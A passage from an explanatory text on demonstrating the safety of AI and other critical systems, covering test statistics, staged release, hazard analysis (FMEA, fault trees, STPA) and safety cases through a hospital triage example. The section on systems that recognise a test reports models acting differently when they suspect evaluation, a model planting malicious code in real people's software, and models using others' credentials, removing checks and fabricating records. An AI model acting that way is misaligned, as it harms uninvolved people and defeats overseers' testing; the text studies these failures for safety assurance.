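A limit such as one missed emergency in 2,000 is useful only if the hospital can tell whether a new version meets it. Suppose a version ranks 500 urgent patients and misses none. Its true miss rate could still be one in 300, because a version with that rate would miss none of 500 patients about one time in five.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same chance $p$ of failing, and no trial affects another. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. This falls as $p$ rises, so a long run without failures makes a high failure rate hard to believe. The usual cut-off is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

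$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, $n$ trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The hospital would need 3,000 urgent patients without a miss to support a limit of one in 1,000, and 6,000 to support one in 2,000. If the assistant misses one patient, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the hospital needs over 50 percent more cases to support the same limit.

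As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, the 95 percent means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the failure rate is below the bound. Suppose nine out of ten versions from a careless supplier miss just over one urgent patient in 1,000, and the tenth never misses any. About 5 percent of the bad versions would pass a test on 3,000 patients, as would all of the good ones, so nearly a third of the versions that passed would be bad.

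Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad version will pass. If the supplier submits a bad version every month and the hospital tests each on 3,000 fresh cases, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will pass within a year.

The same test also rejects good versions. A version that misses one urgent patient in 10,000 has a tenth of the miss rate the limit allows, but it has a 26 percent chance of missing at least one in 3,000 cases. The hospital can reduce both kinds of error only by testing on more patients.

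### Targets too strict to test

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every traffic death. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, puts this at 12.5 years of non-stop driving for 100 cars at 25 mph. A large commercial fleet could cover the distance sooner, but its passengers and everyone else on the road would be taking part in the test.

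Aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is far stricter. Under the rule of three, testing to that target would require three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft more than 340 years of nonstop flying.

A looser target would be hard to defend, though this one may sound absurdly strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calls targets at this level "ultra-high" and notes that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and any of them could fail.

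They approached the problem by asking how long a program that has not yet failed will keep working. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the program survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An observer would need to have seen 19,000 failure-free hours to be 95 percent sure of the next 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

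Engineers can shorten the testing of a physical structure by overloading it, because a bridge that has held 200 tonnes will hold 100. This does not work for software, which usually fails on a particular combination of inputs rather than under excessive load. A program that has handled thousands of difficult cases can still fail on one that looks easy.

Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in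 5,000 years of running.

A developer's past successes provide only limited evidence that its next product will meet its target. If a team's last $n$ products all met the target, and nothing else is known about the team, the expected chance that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90 percent, far below the near-certainty that an airliner needs. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all these kinds of evidence increases confidence, but not enough to confirm that complex software meets an ultra-high target.

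*The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) similarly finds that statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing for both ordinary and fault-tolerant software.

Both papers are more than 30 years old, and computers can now run tests far faster. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times the distance its cars had driven on roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. But how much these tests reveal depends on how realistic the simulator is. If the simulator's programmers never thought of a pedestrian lying under a car, 10 billion simulated miles will not show what the car does then.

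Regulators deal with this in different ways. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation authorities ask manufacturers to show that they followed demanding development practices, rather than to prove statistically that their software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good development as well as independent checks, including statistical tests. It can ask for both because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so a single system usually doesn't have to meet an ultra-high reliability target.

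### Using what engineers already know

If tests alone cannot provide enough evidence, engineers have to add what they knew beforehand, which they can do with Bayesian statistics. An engineer starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it as test results come in.

Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution. An engineer may have good reasons to be 90 percent sure that a failure rate is below some figure, but no idea how to divide that 90 percent among all the rates below it. The usual advice is to choose a convenient mathematical curve, but when a test produces no failures, that choice can largely determine the answer, as it did for the rare heavy loads on a bridge. Strigini complains that this makes engineers pretend to know more than they do.

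Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by using only the beliefs that the engineer can defend. Many prior distributions fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

Suppose a company is 90 percent confident, before any road tests, that its cars are 100 times safer than the target of one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues report that it would then need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent sure of meeting the target, which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the company starts with only 10 percent confidence, it needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. Good prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but 69 million miles is still a lot to drive before selling any cars.

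### The arithmetic of staged release

A developer using staged release gives a system to a few users first and widens its use as the record of safe operation grows. Bishop and colleagues set out to calculate how quickly the developer can do this. They ask how likely a mishap is in the next stage, given that none has happened so far, rather than trying to establish the lifetime accident rate. A modest amount of evidence is enough to estimate the risk in the next stage.

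Let $P$ be the confidence, before release, that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause a mishap of the relevant kind. Let $k$ be the size of the next stage as a multiple of past safe operation, so $k=5$ means five times as many patients or miles as before.

Now suppose that the system does have a fault, and let $x$ be the chance that a system with that fault would have got through the past operation safely. It would get through the past operation and the next stage together with probability $x^{k+1}$. The chance that it gets through the past safely and then fails in the next stage is therefore $x - x^{k+1}$. The overall chance of a safe past, allowing for both sound and faulty systems, is $P + (1-P)x$. Dividing one by the other gives the chance of a mishap in the next stage. Nobody knows $x$, so the method assumes the worst:

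$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1} \; \frac{(1-P)\,(x - x^{k+1})}{P + (1-P)\,x}.$$

The most dangerous faults are those that occur at a rate somewhere between often and extremely rarely. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and an extremely rare one will probably not appear in the next stage either.

For $P = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the maximum is at $x \approx 0.69$. A system with this fault would have had a 69 percent chance of a safe past and would have an 84 percent chance of a mishap in the next stage. The formula gives

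$$\frac{0.1 \times (0.69 - 0.69^6)}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.69} \approx \frac{0.058}{0.969} \approx 0.06,$$

or about 6 percent. If the hospital were 90 percent sure that its assistant had no dangerous fault, and the assistant had safely ranked 1,000 patients, the chance of a mishap among the next 5,000 would be at most 6 percent.

Before the assistant had ranked any patients, the chance of a mishap was at most 10 percent, because only a faulty assistant could cause one. The first 1,000 patients lowered that maximum to 6 percent. Most of the reassurance comes from the prior confidence, $P$, so a hospital that overestimates $P$ will badly underestimate the risk. If $P$ were really 50 percent, the maximum chance of a mishap for the same 5,000 patients would be 35 percent.

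Smaller steps need less prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues calculated how much a developer needs for stages of different sizes:

| Next stage, as a multiple of past safe operation | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | Prior confidence needed for a 99% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, where the next stage is 100 times as large as anything before it, past operation adds almost nothing to a developer's confidence. A developer who wants to be 95 percent sure of that stage has to be about 95 percent sure before counting that operation.

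### How fast a fleet can grow

The calculation measures the next stage in miles or patients, but managers plan in months. If the number of cars stays the same, miles and months are interchangeable, and at $k = 5$ one safe year supports five more. If the fleet grows, it reaches the same mileage limit in less than five years.

Suppose a factory adds the same number of cars every month. The fleet's size is then proportional to the time $t$ since production began, and the total distance it has driven is proportional to $t^2$. The fleet can continue until that total is $k+1$ times as large, which happens at time $t\sqrt{k+1}$. The time remaining is

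$$\left(\sqrt{k+1} - 1\right)t.$$

At $k = 5$ this is about $1.45t$, so one safe year supports only another 17 months of operation. The period is shorter if the company opens more factories. In one example by Bishop and colleagues, production quadruples after five years, and the period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. It takes about three more years without a mishap for the period to recover.

They also work through the early tests of a self-driving car. The developer is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is very low and wants a 90 percent chance of no mishap, which allows $k = 3$. After one car drives for a month, three can drive for the second month and nine for the third. If no mishap occurs, the fleet will have completed 13 car-months of safe driving, enough to support another 39, or a little over four months for the same nine cars.

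### When the calculation applies

The method assumes that the system does not change. Every update breaks this assumption unless the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits a driverless mining truck, whose owners avoid changing anything critical, much better than a consumer car that its maker keeps upgrading.

Test results are also a good guide to safety after release only if the system is used under similar conditions. Safe driving in summer is poor evidence of safe driving in winter, and a single test car cannot cover every region where the full fleet will operate. If a hospital tries its AI assistant only on weekday mornings, it learns little about how the assistant will perform on Saturday nights.

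Separate uses, or "demands", must also be independent, with the same chance of a mishap each time. This is roughly true of car trips if mishaps are rare, but less true of patients during an epidemic, when hundreds may arrive in a week with the same unfamiliar disease. The assistant may get all of these cases right or all of them wrong, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

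The hospital's assistant fails an even more basic condition, because it will sometimes rank an urgent patient too low and so nobody can be 90 percent sure that it has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues admit that such confidence is usually impossible for complex systems that rely on machine learning. One remedy, which works only for short stages, is to let $P$ stand for the confidence that mishaps are rare enough that the next stage will probably not contain one. Another is to apply the calculation to a simple safety monitor. Engineers may be able to check such a monitor thoroughly, but it may not recognise every hazard in traffic or in an emergency department.

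A single mishap also destroys all the confidence that the method has built up. Early on, this is sensible, because a car that is supposed to have one serious accident in 100 million kilometres but has one in its first 100,000 is probably much worse than its makers believed. Later it is too harsh, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident.

A death caused by a wrong ranking is easy to miss, so the hospital would also have to follow up its patients before counting the first 1,000 as safe.

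### Koopman's objection

Koopman argues that developers should not use staged release to find out whether a system is safe. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on self-driving cars, he objects that this exposes other road users to undue risk. His slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), reject three versions of the idea: building up confidence mile by mile, deploying in phases, and arguing that a system is "probably perfect". The method of Bishop and colleagues is a "probably perfect" argument, since it starts from the probability that a system has no dangerous fault.

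The people in the first stage have the most reason to complain. They face the full 10 percent in the earlier example, because there is no past operation to reduce it, while later users get most of the benefit from what the developer learns. Some of them, such as pedestrians, have not agreed to take part.

Koopman would expand a system's use according to how well experience supports its safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough. This can warn of problems before anyone is hurt. Suppose the hospital's safety case relies on a nurse rechecking the routine queue every 30 minutes, but records show that on busy nights she rechecks it every 50. The hospital would then have a reason to stop expanding the system's use, even if no patient had been harmed and a count of safe patients favored continuing.

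Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (2020) likewise treats testing as only one part of the decision to deploy, alongside engineering rigour, feedback from operation and an open safety culture.

The two sides are closer than Koopman's slides suggest. Bishop and colleagues also need strong evidence before the first car is deployed, because without it $P$ is low and the calculation permits very little. They describe their method as a way to keep risk at a level that somebody has already judged acceptable. Koopman's approach also involves a gamble, since a good safety case can be wrong and the first real users would be the ones to discover the error. His objection is strongest against a developer who has little evidence besides a record of safe miles and treats each safe month as permission to double the fleet.

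### Releasing to everyone at once

Staged release reduces the damage from a bad update, whatever its limits as proof. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers worldwide that ran its Falcon software. The file made them crash, and many could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand because they could not start up to download a correction.

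CrowdStrike had checked the file with an automatic validator, but the validator had a bug of its own and passed it. Customers could choose to delay new versions of the main program, but not files of this type, which carried information about new methods of attack. Delaying these files leaves customers exposed to new attacks, but a short trial would have been enough to reveal the fault. If a file crashes half the computers that receive it, the chance that none of ten computers crashes is about one in 1,000. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these files.

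A small first stage is much less likely to reveal rare faults. If an update to a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem, while a full release to ten million would harm about 100 people. A trial also has to last long enough for the harm to appear, which may take months if the chatbot gives bad medical advice.

### Systems that recognise a test

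All these calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. A bridge behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model may act differently, as Robinson warned, if it picks up clues that it is being tested, such as invented data or a tool that gives inconsistent replies. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to recognise a test.

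The British government's AI Security Institute drew on its tests of models before release for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026. In 96 percent of cases in one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three would normally put the failure rate below one in 1,000. But if the model suspects a test in 96 percent of the runs, only 120 show what it does when it has no such suspicion. In general, if the model suspects a test in a share $a$ of $n$ runs, and its behaviour when suspicious reveals nothing about its behaviour otherwise, the bound becomes

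$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}.$$

For 120 runs this is one in 40, which is 25 times weaker. The developer would need 75,000 tests to get back to one in 1,000. Even that might not be enough, because the few scenarios that raise no suspicion may be unusually simple. If the model suspected a test every time, further tests would not help.

This is the most pessimistic reading. A model may suspect that it is being tested but behave as it otherwise would, in which case the ordinary bound still holds. The developer therefore needs to know both how often the model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

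There is not much evidence yet on what testing and staged release can show. Anthropic reported that test awareness shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in a test because of their training or because they recognised the test.

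An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respected warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being tested. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases, but also in 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

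The model's behavior depended on what it guessed the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, the figure fell to 23 percent, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The study covered only six models, and its test cases matched real ones only approximately.

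OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. Such a test may therefore be good enough to choose between two versions of a model, but a gate that requires a failure rate below one in 1,000 needs the test to measure the rate accurately.

A model can also behave dangerously while believing that nothing is real. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour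 in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is simulated.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Running more tests of the same kind would only narrow the statistical uncertainty around an estimate that might not hold in real use.

### Getting evidence closer to real use

Developers can make tests harder for a model to detect by making them more realistic. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. For longer tasks, another model has to imitate the tools' replies, and inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the test. Later models may also detect tests that earlier ones did not.

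OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures, changing the task after each attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were in their way, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search finds rare faults better than random testing does, but it does not measure how often they occur. The rule of three does not apply, because the agents choose their cases rather than drawing them from ordinary use. If 3,000 attempts find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the agents were at finding failures.

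Observing real use avoids most of the artificial clues, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, as OpenAI acknowledges. A developer may also be unwilling to let some failures happen even once.

Unlike many developers, the hospital could run a new version silently. The assistant would rank every real patient while nurses sorted them as usual without seeing its rankings. It would receive the same notes as in normal use, with nothing to mark them as a test, and a wrong ranking could not delay anyone's treatment. Doctors would later establish which patients had been urgent, and the hospital would count how many of them the assistant had missed.

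A silent trial addresses part of Koopman's objection, because it collects evidence from real patients without putting them at risk. It cannot show how nurses will behave once they can see the rankings, including whether they will rely on them too much. If the hospital sees 600 urgent patients a month, the trial would also have to run for five months without a miss to support a limit of one in 1,000, but the supplier releases a new version every month.

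## Hazard analysis and safety cases

Testing cannot keep pace with the assistant's updates, so whoever controls the gate has to decide partly on documents. The two most important are a hazard analysis, which sets out how the assistant could contribute to a patient's death or injury, and a safety case, which argues that the hospital has dealt with those dangers well enough. The safety case depends on the hazard analysis because the hospital cannot show that it has controlled a danger it has not identified.

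### Failure modes and fault trees

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work upwards from a system's components, listing how each could fail and tracing the effects. They then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) includes this step in its account of FMEA for machine learning. If the link that carries pulse readings to the hospital's assistant sometimes drops one, analysts might score that failure 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 6 for difficulty of detection on scales of 1 to 10, which makes 162. The number can mislead, because a rare failure that kills a patient (10 × 2 × 5) gets the same 100 as a common one that causes a short delay (2 × 10 × 5).

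Fault tree analysis works downwards from a bad outcome. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. Analysts join the events that could cause the outcome with logic gates. An OR gate means that any one event is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Suppose an urgent patient waits unseen if the patient lands in the routine queue AND the nurse's recheck misses them. The patient lands there if the intake notes omit a symptom (one urgent patient in 1,000), OR the assistant misreads the notes (one in 500), OR the screen shows an old list (one in 2,000). If the recheck misses one such patient in ten, and the events are independent, the chance is about

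$$(0.001 + 0.002 + 0.0005) \times 0.1 = 0.00035,$$

or one in 2,900. Analysts also look for the smallest combinations of events that produce the outcome, which they call minimal cut sets. In this tree each one contains two events. A set with only one event would mean that a single fault could leave the patient waiting.

Both methods suit machines whose parts wear out or break, but they are weaker for accidents in which every part works as specified, like the one at the English chemical reactor.

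### STPA step by step

STPA is a four-step method based on Leveson's theory that accidents are failures of control. Analysts use it to look for unsafe actions, whether or not anything has broken.

Analysts begin by identifying the losses and hazards and restating each hazard as a constraint that forbids it. For example, the hazard "an urgent patient waits in the routine queue" becomes the constraint "urgent patients must not wait in the routine queue". Leveson and Thomas advise listing about seven to ten hazards and not using the word "unsafe" to describe them, because the list should define what "unsafe" means.

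In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Downward arrows show control actions, such as commands and rules, and upward arrows show feedback. The hospital's diagram would show the supplier changing the assistant through updates, managers setting rules for the nurses, nurses overruling the assistant, and the assistant moving patients between queues. An AI system can be hard to place in the diagram. Doctors control it if they may ignore its advice, but if the hospital requires them to follow that advice, the system in effect controls them, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems*.

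In the third step, analysts ask how each control action could cause a hazard. There are four possibilities, shown here for one of the assistant's actions, moving a patient from the routine queue to the urgent one.

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not happen | The assistant leaves a patient in the routine queue after the patient has become urgent |
| It happens and causes a hazard | The assistant moves up so many mild cases that urgent patients wait behind them |
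| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant moves a patient up an hour after a nurse recorded falling blood pressure |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant moves a patient up, then back down before anyone has seen them |

A full description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. The first row would read: "The assistant does not move a patient to the urgent queue when measurements taken since intake show that the patient has become urgent, so an urgent patient waits in the routine queue."

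In the fourth step, analysts look for causal scenarios that explain how this could happen. The assistant may read only the intake notes and so miss later measurements. A nurse may record low blood pressure and do nothing more, believing that the assistant will read the measurement. The assistant may reorder the patients correctly while the screen at the nurses' desk still shows the old order. Or the supplier may have changed the assistant to read each patient's record only once, instead of every ten minutes, to save computing costs.

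Each scenario suggests a requirement. The assistant must rank a patient again within, say, two minutes of a new measurement, and the screen must show when it last did so. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which analyses a hospital robot, notes that analysts can write such requirements so that engineers can test them. The hospital could use a test copy of the system, enter a falling blood pressure for an invented patient, and time how long the patient takes to move up the ranking. A version that ranked thousands of stored intake notes perfectly could still fail this test.

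### STPA applied to AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three kinds of AI system, with Rismani carrying out the analyses. The first, from the Netherlands, predicts sepsis in premature babies. Rismani analyzed it using a published paper and a meeting with the developers. The second, from Canada, learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient and delivers it without a person approving each dose. That analysis drew on eight months of meetings with two researchers. The third was a group of text-to-image systems that artists use to plan videos, which Rismani analyzed using eight interviews and a 15-person workshop.

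The four steps worked for all three with some changes, which the team wrote up as a guideline called PHASE. Analysts using PHASE draw boundaries around the stages of development and use, since developers control their data and design choices but not exactly what a model learns. The analysts also look for losses that arise when retraining, an update or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards. Engineers pay less attention to such losses in standard STPA because they usually apply it to systems with fixed capabilities.

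One hazard in the sepsis study was a clinician misdiagnosing a baby after misunderstanding an alert. Testing the model alone might show acceptable accuracy without revealing this hazard. The hospital's assistant could create the same kind of hazard if a nurse took "routine" to mean that it had ruled out an emergency, when it had only found no sign of one in the notes.

The study shows that STPA can be applied to quite different AI systems, but not that it works better than other methods, because nobody tried those methods on the same systems. Rismani also developed the guideline while doing the analyses. The team acknowledges that the results depend on the analyst's choices, and suggests that several people do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

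Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied an imagined AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. Some possible causes of a leak were technical, such as a software bug, and others were organisational. For example, staff might detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because managers wanted the research finished, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. Mylius found several causes that an existing safety case sketch for the same scenario had not made explicit, but the comparison is limited because the sketch was never meant to be complete.

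In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how people might lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. They produced a table of prompts for analysts, covering possibilities such as an AI that obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its goals. They tried it on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency's agent that scans chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to use. They did not compare it with other methods, and they say that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards. They also left out systems with several interacting agents and systems that modify themselves.

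Barrett and colleagues point out that drawing the control structure could help even for systems that may be impossible to control, because the designers might discover that nobody can enforce a necessary constraint. The right decision would then be not to build the system.

### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and at much lower cost. They developed and promote the method, so outside tests are valuable.

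Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. They split the students into three groups to analyse three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system, and wrote down the software safety requirements it found.

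| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The students found the most requirements with STPA, but it also took them the longest, which contradicts the claim of lower cost, at least for beginners. Per hour, STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA, with 23 percent of the requirements against 21 percent. These percentages count only requirements that at least one student found, so a danger that everyone overlooked could not lower anyone's score. None of the three systems used AI.

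Later work on AI has had similar results. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, which extends it to the development process and inner functions of a machine learning component. DeepSTPA identified more hazards, causes and remedies, but took more time and was more complicated. The additional findings are unsurprising, since an analyst who examines more control actions will usually find more that can go wrong.

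These studies count hazards, causes or requirements, and none shows that STPA leads to fewer accidents. The closest evidence comes from a Google pilot, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They identified defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done beforehand. This is encouraging, but it is an estimate made with hindsight and concerns outages rather than injuries. A proper test would compare accident rates in many organisations with and without STPA, which might take decades because serious accidents are rare.

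The hospital still has good reason to use STPA, because it can deal with an unidentified hazard only by luck. But a longer list of hazards doesn't necessarily make the hospital safer, because STPA, like the theory behind it, does not show which hazards are most likely.

### What a safety case contains

The main parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as a set of facts that people can trust, and an argument as an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Excellent test results alone are not a safety case, because the reader still has to work out why they are enough.

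*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a case must state its scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer usually writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then decides. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a safety case suits a conservative gate.

The hospital's top claim might be that, when a nurse rechecks the routine queue every 30 minutes, the March version can sort adult patients with fewer than one urgent patient in 1,000 waiting more than an hour unseen. Four smaller claims could support it.

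| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows the main ways an urgent patient could be left waiting | An STPA analysis that night-shift nurses have reviewed | A near miss with a cause that is not in the analysis |
| The assistant misses fewer than one urgent patient in 1,000 | A silent trial with 3,000 urgent patients and no misses | A new version, a new intake form or an unfamiliar disease |
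| Nurses catch wrong rankings in time | Recheck times, and drills with invented patients | Rechecks every 50 minutes on busy nights |
| The department can cope if the assistant stops | Regular shifts without it | Staff cuts |

The arguments linking the evidence to the claims need as much scrutiny as the evidence itself. The trial supports the second claim only if future patients resemble those in the trial and the hospital uses the version that was tested. If the supplier tested the January version and the hospital uses a different one, the argument fails even if the trial had no flaws.

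### Nuclear power, rail and the Nimrod

Safety cases spread through industries where regulators had once checked only that designs followed detailed rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to complain that companies could follow every rule without thinking about whether their own plant was safe. Nuclear operators now write safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that the European standard EN 50129 requires them in rail and the standard ISO 26262 requires them for electronic systems in cars. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that international guidance also recommends them for radioactive waste.

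In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors, had missed the key dangers and was virtually worthless as a safety tool. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his description of it as "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". Haddon-Cave urged engineers to use safety cases to manage risk rather than to assume safety.

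A bad safety case can be worse than none if people relax because it exists. MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites a review that described a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. At a hospital, a safety case might include a well-written page on a nurse's 30-minute recheck that nobody has ever compared with the time stamps.

### The argument over confirmation bias

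Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, many people wanted the United States to adopt them, and she opposed this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they can find some for almost any system. She thinks reviewers have the same bias.

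Leveson (2014) gave her other objections in a mailing-list debate under the heading *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She argued that regulators cannot be experts on every kind of argument a company might choose, and that they also need far more staff. Norway had about 100 people overseeing 105 offshore installations, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also objected that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work. Some of the safest activities, such as civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, rely on prescribed rules instead.

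Leveson also observed in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who reviewed the paper, called this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation. Leveson herself warned in the later debate that linking national accident rates to styles of regulation is "dicey at best".

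Andrew Rae, a safety researcher who took part in the same debate, replied that prescribed rules have a similar problem. Somebody still has to judge whether a rule suits a particular system, and nothing obliges them to write down why. He saw no reason why well-made safety cases should do worse, but he doubted that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently made them well. Peter Ladkin, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias in the assessors he knew, and pointed out that companies often present the same arguments for the same equipment under both approaches.

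Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms but accept that confirmation bias is a credible one. Defenders of safety cases mostly propose two remedies for it. One is independent challenge, in which a reviewer with no stake in the release tries to refute the argument. The other is to make the authors search for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or mean that its evidence doesn't support it. The last column of the hospital's table is a start, but a serious search would also include a record of who looked for each defeater, how, and what they found.

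Both remedies are sensible, but neither is sufficient. The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser, and authors who must list defeaters can choose ones they know they can answer. Rae suggested experiments to find out which errors reviewers miss, and whether an explicit argument helps reviewers or makes them more trusting. Ten years later, Buhl and colleagues still found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do.

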